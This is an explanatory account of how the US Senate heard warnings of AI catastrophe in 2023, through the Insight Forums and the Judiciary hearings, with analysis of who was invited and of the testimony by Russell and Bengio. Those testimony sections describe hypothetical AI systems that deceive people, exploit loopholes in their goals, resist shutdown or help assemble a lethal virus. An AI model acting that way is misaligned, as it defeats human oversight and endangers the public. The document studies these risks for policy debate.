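# Warnings of AI catastrophe in Congress in 2023: the Senate AI Insight Forums and committee hearings

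## How Congress took expert advice on AI in 2023

In 2023 the United States Congress took advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from researchers, company executives, trade unionists and campaigners. Some of them warned that advanced AI systems could escape human control or help someone kill on a very large scale. Senators heard these warnings in public committee hearings and in nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who controlled the Senate's agenda as majority leader, hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

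### The public warnings of spring 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, and it reached a mass audience within weeks. A more capable model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that May that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, opened the hearing by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, spoken by software that imitated his voice using his Senate speeches.

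By then a campaign to slow the technology down was already under way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, had released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly arrange one themselves. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and, at the extreme, "loss of control of our civilization".

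Kahn (2023) reported the first wave of names a week later in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. A copy the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May puts the count at 27,565. Anyone could add a name through the institute's website, so the total is a better measure of publicity than of expert opinion. Two prominent computer scientists who signed the letter, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, later testified before Congress, where their names mattered more than the total.

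The second public warning was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, as well as Bengio, Russell and one sitting member of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also said that the organisers had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which makes this list firmer evidence of who believed what than the list under the March letter.

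The organisers kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, but this meant that signing it committed nobody to a policy. Executives who opposed a pause and professors who wanted one signed the same sentence. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The organisers cited a poll, without naming the pollster, in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future.

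### What the warnings were about

The witnesses used overlapping words for different dangers, and much of their disagreement is hard to follow without separating them.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. The harm could come from people misusing AI, for example to design a virus, or from an AI system acting on its own. *Extinction risk* is the kind of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out. A person can take catastrophic risk very seriously and still think extinction is very unlikely.

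*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. In July, Blumenthal gave the example of a device "programmed to resist any turning off". Loss of control might cause a catastrophe even if no one intends harm. A terrorist who uses a system that works as instructed to make a weapon also poses a catastrophic risk, but without any loss of control.

*Present harms* are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in housing, surveillance, fraud with cloned voices, and worse working conditions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sorted the dangers by time when he testified in July. He put bias, privacy and misinformation in the short term, misuse of AI for science and engineering in the medium term, and the possible threat to humanity from truly autonomous models in the long term. His short-term group matches present harms,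 and the other two fall under catastrophic risk. He spent his opening remarks on the medium-term danger because he thought it both severe and close.

*Licensing* requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases certain AI models. Under liability, a company can go ahead without permission but must pay for any resulting damage. A company with a duty to disclose risks still decides for itself whether to release a model.

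### Hearings

For a congressional hearing, a committee invites a few witnesses, who submit written testimony and read a short version aloud. Senators then take turns questioning them in public. In the Judiciary Committee, witnesses swear an oath before testifying, and senators may send further questions in writing afterwards. The committee eventually prints the full record.

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law ("the Judiciary subcommittee") held the most important series of hearings for catastrophic risk, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the hearing on 16 May, contains the spoken exchanges, the three witnesses' prepared statements, and written questions from four senators with the answers. It also includes letters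 from outside groups, among them a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute and a letter from a member of the union at Google's parent company. The volume is almost 1,500 pages long, but a report from one advocacy group takes up more than 1,200 of them.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's record from July contains far less material. Its table of contents lists no written follow-up questions, and the only outside document is a newspaper article that Hawley submitted. The record still includes everything Amodei, Bengio and Russell said, so readers can check any quotation from them against it.

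Hearings are the best evidence for what a witness claimed, but weaker evidence for whether the claim was right. Witnesses under oath must be honest, but an honest forecast about AI can still be wrong. Committees also choose whom to invite, so agreement among three witnesses may reflect the invitations more than the views of the field. All three July witnesses had signed the extinction statement eight weeks earlier.

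Blumenthal, who chaired both hearings, changed his emphasis between them. In his opening statement in May, he called the loss of huge numbers of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare" and did not mention extinction. In July he began with the public's fear of an AI device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", spoke of possible human extinction, and listed a licensing regime first among the rules he thought both parties could support. He had read the witnesses' testimony beforehand and told them it reinforced the nightmares, so the choice of witnesses probably explains much of the shift.

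### Schumer's framework and his case for forums

Schumer thought that hearings would not be enough. On 21 June he gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in which he set out both a list of aims and a new procedure. He called the list the SAFE Innovation Framework. Schumer's one-page summary has five objectives:

- **Security:** protect national security, and respond to job losses.
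- **Accountability:** deal with misinformation, bias, copyright and legal liability.
- **Foundations:** align AI with democratic values, protect elections, and keep the Chinese government from writing the rules.
- **Explain:** decide what the government and the public need to know about AI systems.
- **Innovation:** keep the United States in the lead.

The dangers Schumer named on the page were job displacement, misuse by adversaries, disinformation and bias. He did not mention extinction or loss of control there. In the speech, he did mention "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether", but he called innovation the "north star" of the plan. He brought in extinction risk through the forums, including "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among ten proposed topics.

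Schumer argued for the new format partly because AI was changing so fast that slow legislation would be out of date by the time it passed, and partly because Congress had no history of AI law to build on, as it had with labour or health care. Even experts, he said, were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he complained of hearings at which each member asks questions "five minutes at a time, on different issues". He wanted developers, critics, workers and security specialists to argue around one table until they found some agreement.

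In his speech, Schumer said that hearings played an essential role and that committees must remain "the key drivers" of the response to AI. The forums would educate senators, and the committees would still have to write the bills. Axios (2023) summarized the speech less carefully, as saying that hearings were too slow and the wrong format. When his host asked how long legislation would take, Schumer gave no date but said that months would be the proper timeline, according to the CSIS (2023) transcript.

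### What is known about the forums

The forums ran from September to December and were closed to the press and public. Participants took no oath, and there is no public transcript. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but under the rules they could not ask questions. Senators and others immediately complained about the secrecy.

Outsiders' knowledge of the forums comes from three kinds of evidence. Participants submitted written statements, which reliably show their positions but not what they said in the room. Schumer's office released his opening remarks as prepared for delivery. Participants also talked to reporters afterwards. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, collects the attendance lists and many of these accounts and is the fullest public source on the series.

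Participants' recollections of the forums need some care. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that every participant had raised a hand when he asked whether government should regulate AI. This may well be accurate, but it rests on his word, and the question was so broad that a yes committed nobody to licences, a new agency or any other measure. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked all the participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell was in the room, but he was also a party to the argument. His account is even harder to check than Schumer's, because without a transcript nobody outside can match the answers to the names.

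The forums also suffered from the shortage of time that Schumer had complained of. The eighth forum gave one hour to risks and one to solutions, which left its seventeen participants about seven minutes each, even if no senator spoke.

### The calendar

The Judiciary subcommittee held its three hearings before the first forum. Other committees also held hearings on AI. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a hearing on 8 March, two weeks before the pause letter. The same committee scheduled another, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), for ten o'clock on 16 May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due before the Judiciary subcommittee. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts the July hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year; earlier ones had dealt with human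 rights and intellectual property.

Printed hearing records came out slowly. Those for the May and July hearings are dated 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) didn't publish the record of a September 2023 hearing until 2025. In the meantime, people relied on the written testimony that committees posted online.

| Date (2023) | Event | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Hearing, Senate Homeland Security committee | *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities* |
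| 22 March | Open letter, Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4 |
| 16 May | Hearing, Judiciary subcommittee | *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* |
| 16 May | Hearing, Senate Homeland Security committee | *Artificial Intelligence in Government* |
| 30 May | Statement, Center for AI Safety | Extinction risk as a global priority |
| 21 June | Speech by Schumer | SAFE Innovation Framework |
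| 25 July | Hearing, Judiciary subcommittee | *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* |
| 12 September | Hearing, Judiciary subcommittee | *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* |
| 12 September | Hearing, Senate Commerce subcommittee | Transparency in AI |
| 13 September | Forum 1 | Opening discussion of AI's risks and the role of government |
| 24 October | Forum 2 | Innovation |
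| 1 November | Forum 3 | Workforce |
| 1 November | Forum 4 | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health |
| 8 November | Forum 5 | Democracy and elections |
| 8 November | Forum 6 | Privacy and liability |
| 29 November | Forum 7 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
| 6 December | Forum 8 | Risk, alignment and guarding against doomsday scenarios |
| 6 December | Forum 9 | National security |

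The eighth forum's title included "alignment", researchers' term for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It was held on the last day of the series, and few senators attended. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists two who were there for at least part of it, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

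## Who was invited and how the places were divided

Schumer and his three co-hosts filled 165 speaking places over the nine forums. About ten went to people who had publicly cited the danger of catastrophe as a reason to pass laws, and sixteen went to trade unions. All three witnesses at the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 25 July had publicly cited that danger as a reason to pass laws.

### Who counts as a catastrophic-risk voice

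The number of catastrophic-risk voices depends on how the term is defined. Here it means people whose testimony, written statement or signed public declaration gives extinction, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse as a reason to legislate. Signing the pause letter is enough because it called for new regulators, but signing the extinction statement is not enough by itself because it did not call for any law.

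Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and asked the Judiciary subcommittee for licensing in May, so he counts. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is a borderline case. He signed the statement too, but when Schumer described the first forum to reporters, he mentioned Gates only for talking about feeding the hungry (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

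Company staff should be grouped separately from academics and nonprofits, because an AI developer that asks for rules may gain if those rules keep out competitors. Nonprofits also have an interest, since donors fund them because of the danger, but they have no AI products to protect.

| Group | Name | Position in 2023 | Appeared at | Basis for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic or nonprofit | Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | Hearing, 25 July; forum 8 | Testimony; signed both declarations |
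| Academic or nonprofit | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Hearing, 25 July; forum 8 | Testimony; signed both declarations |
| Academic or nonprofit | Max Tegmark | President, Future of Life Institute | Forum 2 | Helped write the pause letter |
| Academic or nonprofit | Malo Bourgon | Chief executive, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Forum 8 | Written statement on loss of control |
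| Academic or nonprofit | Tristan Harris | Co-founder, Center for Humane Technology | Forum 1 | Signed the pause letter |
| Company | Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Hearing, 16 May; forum 1 | Testimony; signed the extinction statement |
| Company | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Hearing, 25 July | Testimony; signed the extinction statement |
| Company | Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Forum 1 | Anthropic's position |
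| Company | Jared Kaplan | Co-founder, Anthropic | Forum 8 | Anthropic's position |
| Company | Aleksander Mądry | Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Forum 8 | OpenAI's position |
| Company | Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and X | Forum 1 | Signed the pause letter |
| Borderline | Gary Marcus | Professor emeritus, New York University | Hearing, 16 May | Signed the pause letter, but testified mostly on other dangers |
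| Borderline | Rocco Casagrande | Executive chairman, Gryphon Scientific | Forum 8 | Expert on biological threats |
| Borderline | Mackenzie Arnold | Head of strategy, Legal Priorities Project | Forum 6 | Employer studies catastrophic risk; spoke on liability |
| Borderline | Bill Gates | Former chief executive, Microsoft | Forum 1 | Signed the extinction statement only |
| Borderline | Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive, Google | Forums 1 and 9 | Raised existential risk, by one account |
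| Borderline | Jason Matheny | President, RAND | Hearing, 8 March | National-security expert |

The case for including Clark, Kaplan and Mądry is the weakest in the company group, and a stricter reader could leave all three out, because they count mainly through their employers. Clark and Kaplan worked at Anthropic, whose warning about misuse Amodei had given senators in July. Mądry ran the OpenAI team that assesses catastrophic dangers from new models.

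Marcus is hard to place for a different reason. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a reprint of the pause letter, lists him and Harris among the early signatories, which would be grounds to include him. But his testimony alone might not qualify him, since he spent most of his time at the hearing on unreliable systems and misinformation.

The evidence that Schmidt raised existential risks comes from a single anonymous attendee. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, quoted the attendee as saying that both Musk and Schmidt had raised them. The attendee did not say what Schmidt wanted Congress to do about these risks. When Schmidt returned for the ninth forum, on national security, he argued for more government money to speed up AI development, according to people who spoke to Miller.

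Sources also differ on who represented the Center for Humane Technology at the first forum. The trade association CDIA, which compiled the 22 names from news accounts, listed Harris but not his colleague Aza Raskin. The center's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) describes both men as invited speakers. Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that several technology executives planned to hand their seats to deputies after lunch. Harris and Raskin could have shared a place in the same way, but no public record shows whether they did.

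The roster probably misses someone, since one of the less famous forum guests may also have signed the pause letter.

### Witnesses at other hearings

Matheny is an example of how the subject reached Congress through national security as well as AI safety campaigns. He led RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government. He testified to the Senate Homeland Security committee on 8 March, before either public declaration appeared, and to the House Science Committee in June. Also on 8 March, a House Oversight subcommittee heard Schmidt and Mądry, who was then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

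Schumer later invited several other witnesses from these hearings to the forums. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University testified with Matheny in March and attended the second forum. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, testified with Matheny in June and attended the first forum.

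### Safety groups without a place

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had no place at any of the nine forums. Neither did the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. Geoffrey Hinton, the retired Toronto computer scientist who was the statement's first signatory, is also missing from every forum's list.

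The Future of Life Institute did slightly better. Its only contribution to the May hearing was the memorandum in the printed record. This put its proposals on file, but senators could not question the institute about them, and few were likely to read them. In October the institute received one forum place, for Tegmark, in the session on innovation with investors such as Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. He was not in the December session on doomsday scenarios.

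The Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Humane Technology had three places between them in the whole series. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, had three by itself, as did Google, and Microsoft had four. The companies had less weight in the argument about catastrophe than these totals suggest, because Microsoft's representatives came to speak about subjects such as education, elections and military technology. ITIF, however, had a representative at the eighth forum.

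The lists record only who came, so they may leave out people the hosts wanted. Government Technology reported that Schumer called many of the first forum's guests himself, and that Amazon declined its invitation because of a board meeting. Whether the Center for AI Safety or Hinton received a similar call is unknown.

### The division of the 165 places

The table below gives the number of places at each forum and how many were held by unions and by people who warn of catastrophic risk. It leaves out borderline cases.

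| Forum | Places | Unions | Catastrophic-risk voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening discussion | 22 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Democracy and elections | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 8. Risk and doomsday scenarios | 17 | 1 | 5 |
| 9. National security | 21 | 1 | 0 |
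| **Total** | **165** | **16** | **10** |

Catastrophic-risk speakers therefore held ten places, about 6 percent of the total. Five went to academics and nonprofits and five to company staff. Adding the borderline cases, with Schmidt counted twice, raises the ten to fifteen, or 9 percent. Leaving out Clark, Kaplan and Mądry instead lowers the ten to seven, or 4 percent. The group was small on any of these counts, and it spoke almost entirely at the first and eighth forums.

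People warning of catastrophic risk were a minority even at the eighth forum, which the hosts had set aside for the subject. They held five of the seventeen places (29 percent), or six if Casagrande is counted. Two of the five were company employees, and the other three were Bengio, Russell and Bourgon. The remaining guests included a venture capitalist, the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, a union representative and researchers on AI's social effects. Fifteen of the seventeen guests filed papers, according to the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The two who did not were Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the main American union federation, and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University.

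Russell told Miller that he was "a little surprised" to find people at this forum with a financial interest in denying extreme risk. The objection has some merit, but Kaplan and Mądry also worked for companies with money at stake, and they argued that the risk was real. Excluding all investors and developers would have reduced conflicts of interest but also removed much of the disagreement.

Miller sorted the 108 attendees of the first six forums by sector. Of these, 44 (about 41 percent) came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Around ten people fall outside these groups, including two state officials from Michigan and Utah. The civil-society category combines think tanks of the left and right with unions and civil-rights groups. It includes both the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the retail workers' union, which want very different things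 from Congress.

Miller also counted thirteen union representatives among the first 127 attendees. The guest lists show fourteen if Ballantyne counts as a union representative. Her second appearance, at the eighth forum, and that of Matthew Biggs, president of a federation of engineers' unions, at the ninth bring the total to sixteen, almost one place in ten. Nearly a third of the unions' places were at the workforce forum, so most of the other forums had only one union representative at a table of fifteen or twenty people.

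All these figures count places, and a few people held more than one. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, wrote of 165 guests, but the lists contain 161 different names. In her account of the ninth forum, Miller described Schmidt as one of only two speakers to attend more than once, but her own lists and the names from the first forum show four. Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first forum and appear again in the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The fourth is Ballantyne. The office's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* confirms her first appearance, and the evidence for her second is Miller's list. Three of the four returned for the session on national security, and none of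 them represented a safety group.

### The panel of 25 July

The Judiciary subcommittee's July hearing reversed these proportions. Its three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, all clearly meet the counting rule. The subcommittee heard from no union, civil-rights group or sceptic that day. Its May panel had been more mixed, with Christina Montgomery of IBM, who opposed licensing, appearing alongside Altman and Marcus. In July, senators who wanted to hear that extinction was a remote worry, or that licences would protect large companies, had to raise the point themselves.

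A small panel also gives each witness far more time. At the first forum, according to Jalonick and O'Brien, each participant had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice. The July witnesses could answer follow-up questions through a whole hearing. Bengio and Russell testified in July and then attended the eighth forum as well. Catastrophic-risk voices therefore had more influence than one would infer from their 6 percent of forum places, but less than one would infer from the July hearing alone.

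### The dispute over closed doors and corporate guests

Complaints about the forums began before the first one met. Seddiq reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had told reporters two days earlier that technology companies would be able to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them". Delangue, himself a guest, wrote that the list might not be "the most representative and inclusive". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said there was widespread doubt about whether the guests represented the public's concerns. The day before the forum, Lazzaro (2023) made a similar complaint about who was taking part in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*.

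The guest list supports part of this criticism, since people from industry held most of the seats. Twelve of the 22 people at the first forum were current or former heads or founders of technology companies, and two more ran trade associations. The remaining eight included three union presidents, two civil-rights leaders, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how to audit algorithms, so Lazzaro was wrong to later describe the list as only powerful technology executives. Warren was also wrong that nobody would push back. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Harris or Raskin criticised Meta's language model in front of the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

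Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Jalonick and O'Brien reported that he asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" for advice and then shut out the public. He also had a rival approach to defend, a licensing system he had proposed with Blumenthal.

Warren left the forum angry about its rules. She told Raw Story that her state had not sent her to Washington "not to ask questions", and called the arrangement a "terrible precedent". In Fortune (2023), which collected her remarks and Hawley's, the hosts' answer was that the subject is highly technical and senators needed to hear from experts. That answer doesn't explain why reporters could not listen to the experts too.

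Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, made a better argument for closed doors. He told Lazzaro that without cameras, no senator was looking for a partisan moment on television. He found the senators well informed and saw about eighty congressional staff taking notes. Schumer said after the first forum that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished". Both men had reasons to think well of the event, but regular viewers of technology hearings would recognise the partisan behaviour that Capps said was absent.

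In *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, the German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation in Washington, thought it useful for lawmakers sometimes just to listen. But it saw limited value in prepared remarks from chief executives if senators could not ask questions afterwards, and it wanted later forums to include a wider range of experts.

The hosts answered complaints about balance mostly with a promise. Before the first forum, Schumer said the series would be "high-powered, diverse, but above all, balanced", and Heinrich said the hosts would listen to a range of views, Seddiq reported. In his November opening statement, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) told guests that a balanced group had been "a top priority". Some participants said the lists improved. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth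 forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the first guest list but glad that later ones included more diverse voices. Capps said that by the end "a lot of folks who do real work" had taken part.

The guest lists partly support them. Union leaders held a third of the places at the workforce forum. After the second forum, the actor and director Justine Bateman complained that only one of the 43 guests so far was an artist. The seventh forum included a musician and the chief negotiator of the actors' union. But most of the 21 guests at the ninth forum came from technology, defence or national-security organisations, with only two civil-liberties groups and one union represented, and Miller thought it perhaps the least balanced of all. Far more senators attended the first forum than any later one, so the broader sessions also had smaller audiences. Stoyanovich called the first forum perhaps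 the most visible.

A balanced guest list did not guarantee equal speaking time. Several people told Miller that the head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI got a notable share of the discussion at the fourth forum. Dominique Harrison, who had come to discuss discrimination in banking, said there was not enough time for her to raise her hand again.

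## What researchers and safety nonprofits told Congress

Russell, Bengio, Bourgon and Tegmark all told senators that companies were trying to build AI systems more capable than people, and that nobody knew how to control such systems. They disagreed about what Congress should do. Bourgon and Tegmark wanted the government to ban the most powerful systems until scientists knew how to make them safe. Russell and Bengio had both signed the March letter asking for a pause, but neither repeated the request at the July hearing, where they concentrated on rules and research that could begin at once.

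### Russell and the problem of control

Russell had worked in AI for more than 40 years and spent most of the last ten on what he called the problem of control. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, he put it as a question: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?"

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, traced the problem to the way engineers normally build AI, which he called the "standard model". People choose an objective, such as checkmate or a destination on a map, and build a machine that finds a way to reach it. Things go wrong when the objective leaves out something people care about. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

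A weak system with a bad objective does little damage, but a very capable one could pursue its objective by acquiring resources, deceiving people about its intentions and stopping them from interfering. It would not need to hate anyone or be conscious. Russell compared the situation to losing at chess against a better program. The system also would not need a robot body, since AI systems could already send email, buy things online and hire people.

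Russell's example for the senators was social media. Companies train software to select posts so that users click as often as possible. The software can do this by learning what a user likes, or by slowly changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He thought people with extreme views were more predictable, so the software would push users towards extremes even though nobody had intended it.

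The evidence for this was thinner than his opening statement suggested. He told senators that the algorithms had learned to get clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". In writing, he cited theory and simulations for the claim about manipulation and relied on common sense for the one about polarization. He admitted that nobody outside the companies could run the large experiments needed to test these ideas. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that he had spent three years negotiating for access to one platform's data before the company backed out. Even if the claim about polarization is wrong, the example still illustrates a badly chosen objective, because clicks are not the same as a user's welfare.

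Russell thought language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were worse in this respect because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train them to imitate human writing. People write for reasons, such as selling a product or winning an election, and Russell argued that a model might learn those goals as well as the style. He cited a conversation from February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Russell thought something in the conversation had activated a goal, but a model with no goals could have written the same words just by continuing a love story convincingly.

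The conversation is therefore weak evidence that language models have goals, and Russell wrote only that they "may be forming their own objectives". His case depends more on the fact that nobody could check whether they were. Engineers can look at every number inside a language model without understanding what the numbers do, and good performance doesn't make up for that lack of understanding. Russell's research group had found that an average player could beat supposedly superhuman programs at the board game Go by playing in an unusual style.

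Russell did not claim that ChatGPT was close to human intelligence. He thought more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough to reach it, and that researchers still needed several breakthroughs, for example in planning over long periods. But he warned against relying on this. He cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that human-level AI is near. Russell used it only to argue for preparing early.

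### Russell's remedies

In his opening statement, Russell supported several ideas the subcommittee had already discussed: outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. (Russell, in *AI Regulation*, a version of the statement on his research centre's website, leaves out licensing, but the official record has it and his written testimony asks for it.) He then added four proposals:

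- People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill human beings, particularly if it is attached to nuclear weapons.
- Systems should have a kill switch, which the provider must use if they break into other computers or copy themselves.
- Companies should have to withdraw any system that breaks the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

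Russell expected the recall rule to spur a lot of safety research. He put private spending on human-level AI at roughly $10 billion a month, far more than any government agency could match. His written figure was lower, at $20 billion for the first three months of 2023. A company might go bankrupt if it had to keep its product off the market until it could show that the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to find out how its systems worked, or to redesign them so that it could understand them.

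But a recall comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for defamation, but a recall is no use against a system that people can no longer switch off. Russell accepted that his requirements were necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to draft a rule that would ban only systems that threaten humanity's existence.

In the long run, Russell wanted mathematical proof of safety. He told Blumenthal that nuclear regulators had once accepted designs with one major core accident every 10,000 years, and that the standard was now one every ten million years. He thought AI was at the very beginning of a similar process. Developers mostly made their models safer by having people rate the answers, or by having the model criticise its own answers against written principles. In Russell's nuclear analogy, these methods "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

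Russell also had a plan for criminals and others who would ignore the rules. Ordinary computers run any program that hasn't been identified as malicious. He wanted computers to run a program only if it comes with a proof of safety that the hardware can check. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so a rogue developer would find it very hard to get around the check. But a proof of safety requires a precise statement of what is being proved, and Russell had just said that nobody could define the dangerous systems precisely. As a first step, he proposed that the hardware check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, much as web browsers do. That could work much sooner, but it would only show who made the program.

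### Bengio's four factors

Bengio had helped invent deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most famous prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun of Meta for that work. He told the subcommittee that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and many others now believed it could come "within a few years or decades".

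This is a very wide range. Bengio had revised his estimate largely because ChatGPT showed, to his surprise, that familiar methods had improved enormously with more data and computing power. Such a surprise is a good reason to be less sure of a forecast, but it gives little basis for choosing a new date, and Bengio didn't choose one. He worried most about the short end of the range, around five years, because scientists and governments would need longer than that to prepare.

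Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared an AI's goal to a contract to explain why a capable system might do harm. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still cheat the client. It is similarly difficult to specify a goal for an AI system completely, and a more capable system is better at finding loopholes. It might also work out that it can't achieve its goal if it is turned off, and so resist shutdown. Developers usually close loopholes only after they have been exploited, and Bengio thought that with superhuman AI they might get only a few chances to do so.

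Bengio saw the same problem in present harms, such as face-recognition software that works much worse on Black people although its designers never intended this. Such cases are good evidence that people fail to get what they want from AI systems, but not that a system would resist correction, since a company can retrain or withdraw biased software. He had to support that part of his argument by reasoning about systems that did not yet exist.

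Bengio's testimony listed four factors that determine how much harm an AI system can do: access, alignment, intellectual power and scope of action. Governments can try to use any of them to reduce the danger of scenarios like one he described, in which an AI system orders DNA over the internet and hires people, who may not know what they are part of, to help assemble a lethal and highly contagious virus.

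A terrorist plotting to use AI would first need access to a capable model, so Bengio proposed licensing the companies and people who use such models and keeping the trained models away from everyone else. Alignment determines whether a system would go along with the plot or start one of its own. To address this risk, he wanted independent audits and a ban on powerful systems that were not convincingly safe.

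The system must also be able to design the virus, an ability that depends on its algorithms, computing power and training data. Bengio wanted developers to register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to keep track of the data they used. Finally, the system must be able to place orders and recruit people to turn the design into a real virus. Bengio therefore suggested limits on what highly capable systems could do on the internet, and closer control of biotechnology companies that create modified organisms.

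The scheme has an advantage over waiting for developers to solve alignment, because a government that knows nothing about alignment can still control who has a model or what a biotechnology company may sell. Bengio told Blumenthal that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He mentioned calculations but did not show them, so the number is best read as a sign that he thought regulation would help a great deal.

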